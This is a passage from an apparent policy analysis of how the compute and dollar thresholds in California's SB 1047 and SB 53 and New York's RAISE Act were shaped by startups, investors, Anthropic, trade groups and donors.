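A company near the threshold could have trained its model with just under 10^26 operations and lost little capability. But the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a company that stayed under the threshold would soon have fallen well behind the leaders.

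The deterrent would have been real but probably small in the bill's first years, because a company that could pay for the computing could usually pay for the auditor. Incumbents would have received a little protection they hadn't asked for. Lighter duties for newcomers just over the threshold would have removed most of that protection.

### Startups and their investors

The June and August changes match what startups wanted more closely than what anyone else wanted. Founders had publicly asked for relief, and Wiener said that his wish to spare startups had led to the $100 million requirement. There is no comparable evidence for the other private interests.

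Whether the change hurt the public is less clear. Exempting companies that couldn't build a dangerous model does the public no harm. But when Wiener added the cost test he also removed the performance test, so a cheap model could have matched the most expensive models of 2024 and stayed outside the bill. Newsom later complained that the bill ignored small models that might be just as dangerous. The concession to startups made that criticism more accurate, although the performance test would probably have missed the specialised models he had in mind.

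The investors kept opposing the bill after June, which counts against the view that they captured its thresholds. There are several plausible reasons they did so. The cost test did not address their fear that Meta would stop releasing the open models that startups build on. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in OpenAI, and venture investors hope that a few of their small companies will grow very large, so the bill could still affect companies they funded. The investors also wanted no bill at all, so a concession on the thresholds gave them no reason to stop while a veto was still possible.

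### Wiener's need for votes

A legislator looking for votes would make the concessions that weakened the bill least and pleased the most sympathetic opponents. Both dollar floors fit this description well, since neither would have excluded many models at 2024 prices. Wiener could tell legislators that he had protected startups while still covering every model he was worried about.

Wiener didn't need the cost test to win over the Senate, which had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 when he added it. The Assembly was harder to win, and the bill got 48 votes there, seven more than the majority it needed. Newsom's signature was harder still to get, and he was the person most likely to listen to the founders' complaints.

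The problem with this explanation is that almost any concession would fit it, though at least one threshold change doesn't. The Assembly committee's fixed limit on fine-tuning shifted responsibility sooner to people who adapted very large models, and no voting bloc had obviously asked for that. The committee seems to have been trying to write a clearer rule.

Answering objections to win votes is part of a legislator's job and isn't capture, but private interests can get what they want this way. Startups had a complaint that many Californians would find reasonable, and Wiener needed support, so the thresholds could change without either side paying the other.

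### The governor's experts on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report's section on scope is the most careful official assessment of thresholds like SB 1047's, and it partly supports both sides.

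The experts grouped possible thresholds by whether they measure the developer's size, the cost of building the model, the model's test results, or its effect on the public, such as its number of users. They advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. An exemption based on staff numbers or revenue may be appropriate if the purpose is to protect startups, but test results are a better guide if the purpose is to prevent misuse.

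They also compared the measures on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test a model only after building it and see its effect on the public only after release. SB 1047 imposed duties before training, and a threshold based on test results couldn't have triggered them.

But the experts concluded that compute "should not be used alone". Developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently, different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and the figure doesn't reflect how people will use the model. They thought compute might work best as an inexpensive first filter to pick out developers who deserve a closer look. They strengthened this criticism after receiving more than 60 responses to a draft published in March. Some respondents defended compute thresholds and others wanted a harsher verdict, but all accepted that the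 method had serious flaws.

By this standard SB 1047's final thresholds were weak. Both measured cost, so the second added little information about risk. The experts also thought monetary cost was hard to compare between developers. They warned that a law may fail if companies decide whether it applies to them, as had happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. SB 1047 let developers make the first assessment of their own training costs.

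The February draft was closer to what the experts recommended because it used compute roughly as a filter. Its compute test brought a model under the bill, but the developer could then claim an exemption by reasonably ruling out dangerous capabilities. The exemption's removal in June 2024 is hard to attribute to any funder, since it made the bill stricter for big companies and did nothing for small ones.

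Li had a financial interest in the subject through her startup, World Labs, but it didn't affect the report's advice on developer size. The experts advised against generic thresholds based on size, the kind most useful to a young company. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might also count as small by headcount.

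### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, allows a rough comparison because the Action Fund no longer sponsored it. The California Legislature (2025) lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and a new group, the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. The compute threshold stayed at 10^26, even though in January 2025 President Trump had revoked the executive order it came from.

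The change of sponsor was smaller than it looks, because Nick Beckstead, who founded and leads the Secure AI Project, had been policy lead at CAIS. Before that he ran the FTX Future Fund and spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. The group doesn't disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), so outsiders can't say who paid for its work on SB 53. Beckstead's career makes it likely that effective altruists funded the group, but doesn't prove it.

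Encode's funding was more mixed. According to the Washington Examiner, its founder, Sneha Revanur, told Politico in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar Network's chief executive was among the supporters quoted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office urging Newsom to sign. This makes it even harder to treat the sponsors of either bill as the agents of one group of donors.

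The dollar test changed more than the compute figure did. In early July 2025, SB 53 had no dollar test and covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to cover only developers with annual revenue above $100 million. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that this would spare smaller startups, and that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. This is the clearest sign in either bill that a company influenced a threshold, and Anthropic's proposal would have exempted its smaller rivals.

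Anthropic still had a commercial interest. A company that already publishes its safety plans loses little when the law makes its largest competitors do the same. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and would create "a level playing field".

On 5 September Wiener raised the revenue figure to $500 million. In its analysis for the final hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't name anyone who asked for it. The trade groups probably didn't openly ask for it, since the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained after the change that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than the developer's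 size. In support, they quoted the governor's experts' comments about DeepSeek.

Their members may have disagreed in private. In July the CalChamber coalition had told Wiener that parts of the bill divided the industry, and that legislators should take care "to avoid granting competitive advantages". A higher revenue test helps a well-funded company with few sales, and established companies have reason to dislike it. If a company like World Labs spent $150 million on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations while earning less than $500 million a year, SB 1047 would have imposed every duty on it. Under SB 53 it would mainly have to publish a short report on the model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 therefore resolves most of the objection about companies near the threshold.

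DeepSeek is a weaker example than the trade groups suggested. The company reported training its V3 model on about 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, that comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, so the compute test would have exempted DeepSeek regardless of its revenue.

The trade groups had more success in limiting who could revise the thresholds. The July bill let the Attorney General redefine which large developers it covered. The CalChamber coalition objected to giving that office "unfettered or unchecked authority" and suggested that a legislative committee could review the definition every year. In September Wiener removed that power. The Department of Technology will instead send the Legislature recommendations each year, and only the Legislature can change the definitions. The coalition had requested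 almost the same arrangement in writing two months earlier, so its influence is easier to trace here than in any of SB 1047's threshold changes.

The largest companies also gained from lower penalties, a change separate from the thresholds. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on a model's training compute could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat violation. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that size.

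New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, ended up with the same thresholds. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute across their models. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed rewriting it on the model of SB 53. She signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

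| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| First dollar test | $100 million in compute for one model | $100 million in annual revenue | $100 million in compute across models |
| Final dollar test | Same | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Who backed or carried it | Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Bores and Gounardes |

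New York took California's law as its starting point, so the matching figures don't show that the two states reached the same answer independently. But in both states, the final dollar test spared more companies than the original one.

After California, investors continued the fight in New York. In November 2025, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision, Andreessen Horowitz's super PAC, Leading the Future, announced that it would oppose Bores's next campaign. The bill already exempted any developer that had spent less than $100 million on compute.

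### Money and cause

Funding records are most useful for ruling out explanations. For example, a grant made after the veto can't have shaped the bill. The records can also show that a group had enough money to take part. Without Tallinn's money, the Action Fund could hardly have paid the staff who advised Wiener on the text.

The funding records don't link any payment to a specific clause of the bill. Tallinn's grants to the Action Fund were for general support, and the companies' lobbying reports list bill numbers without mentioning thresholds. Some of the amounts are also uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warns that Tallinn might not complete every grant on its list.

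The timing of a donation also doesn't show whether it prompted a bill. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode gave $10,000 in January 2026 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, days before he introduced an AI safety bill that the group supported. The donation may have encouraged the bill, or it may have rewarded a legislator who was already writing one. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project, which backed the same bill, said that much of the interest came from elected officials who approached the group.

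SB 1047's thresholds moved away from the donors' likely wishes in 2024, but they might have moved further without the donors' money and the Action Fund's arguments against Wiener's other visitors. Only the drafts and emails could show whether they would have, and California's Legislative Open Records Act lets legislators withhold both.
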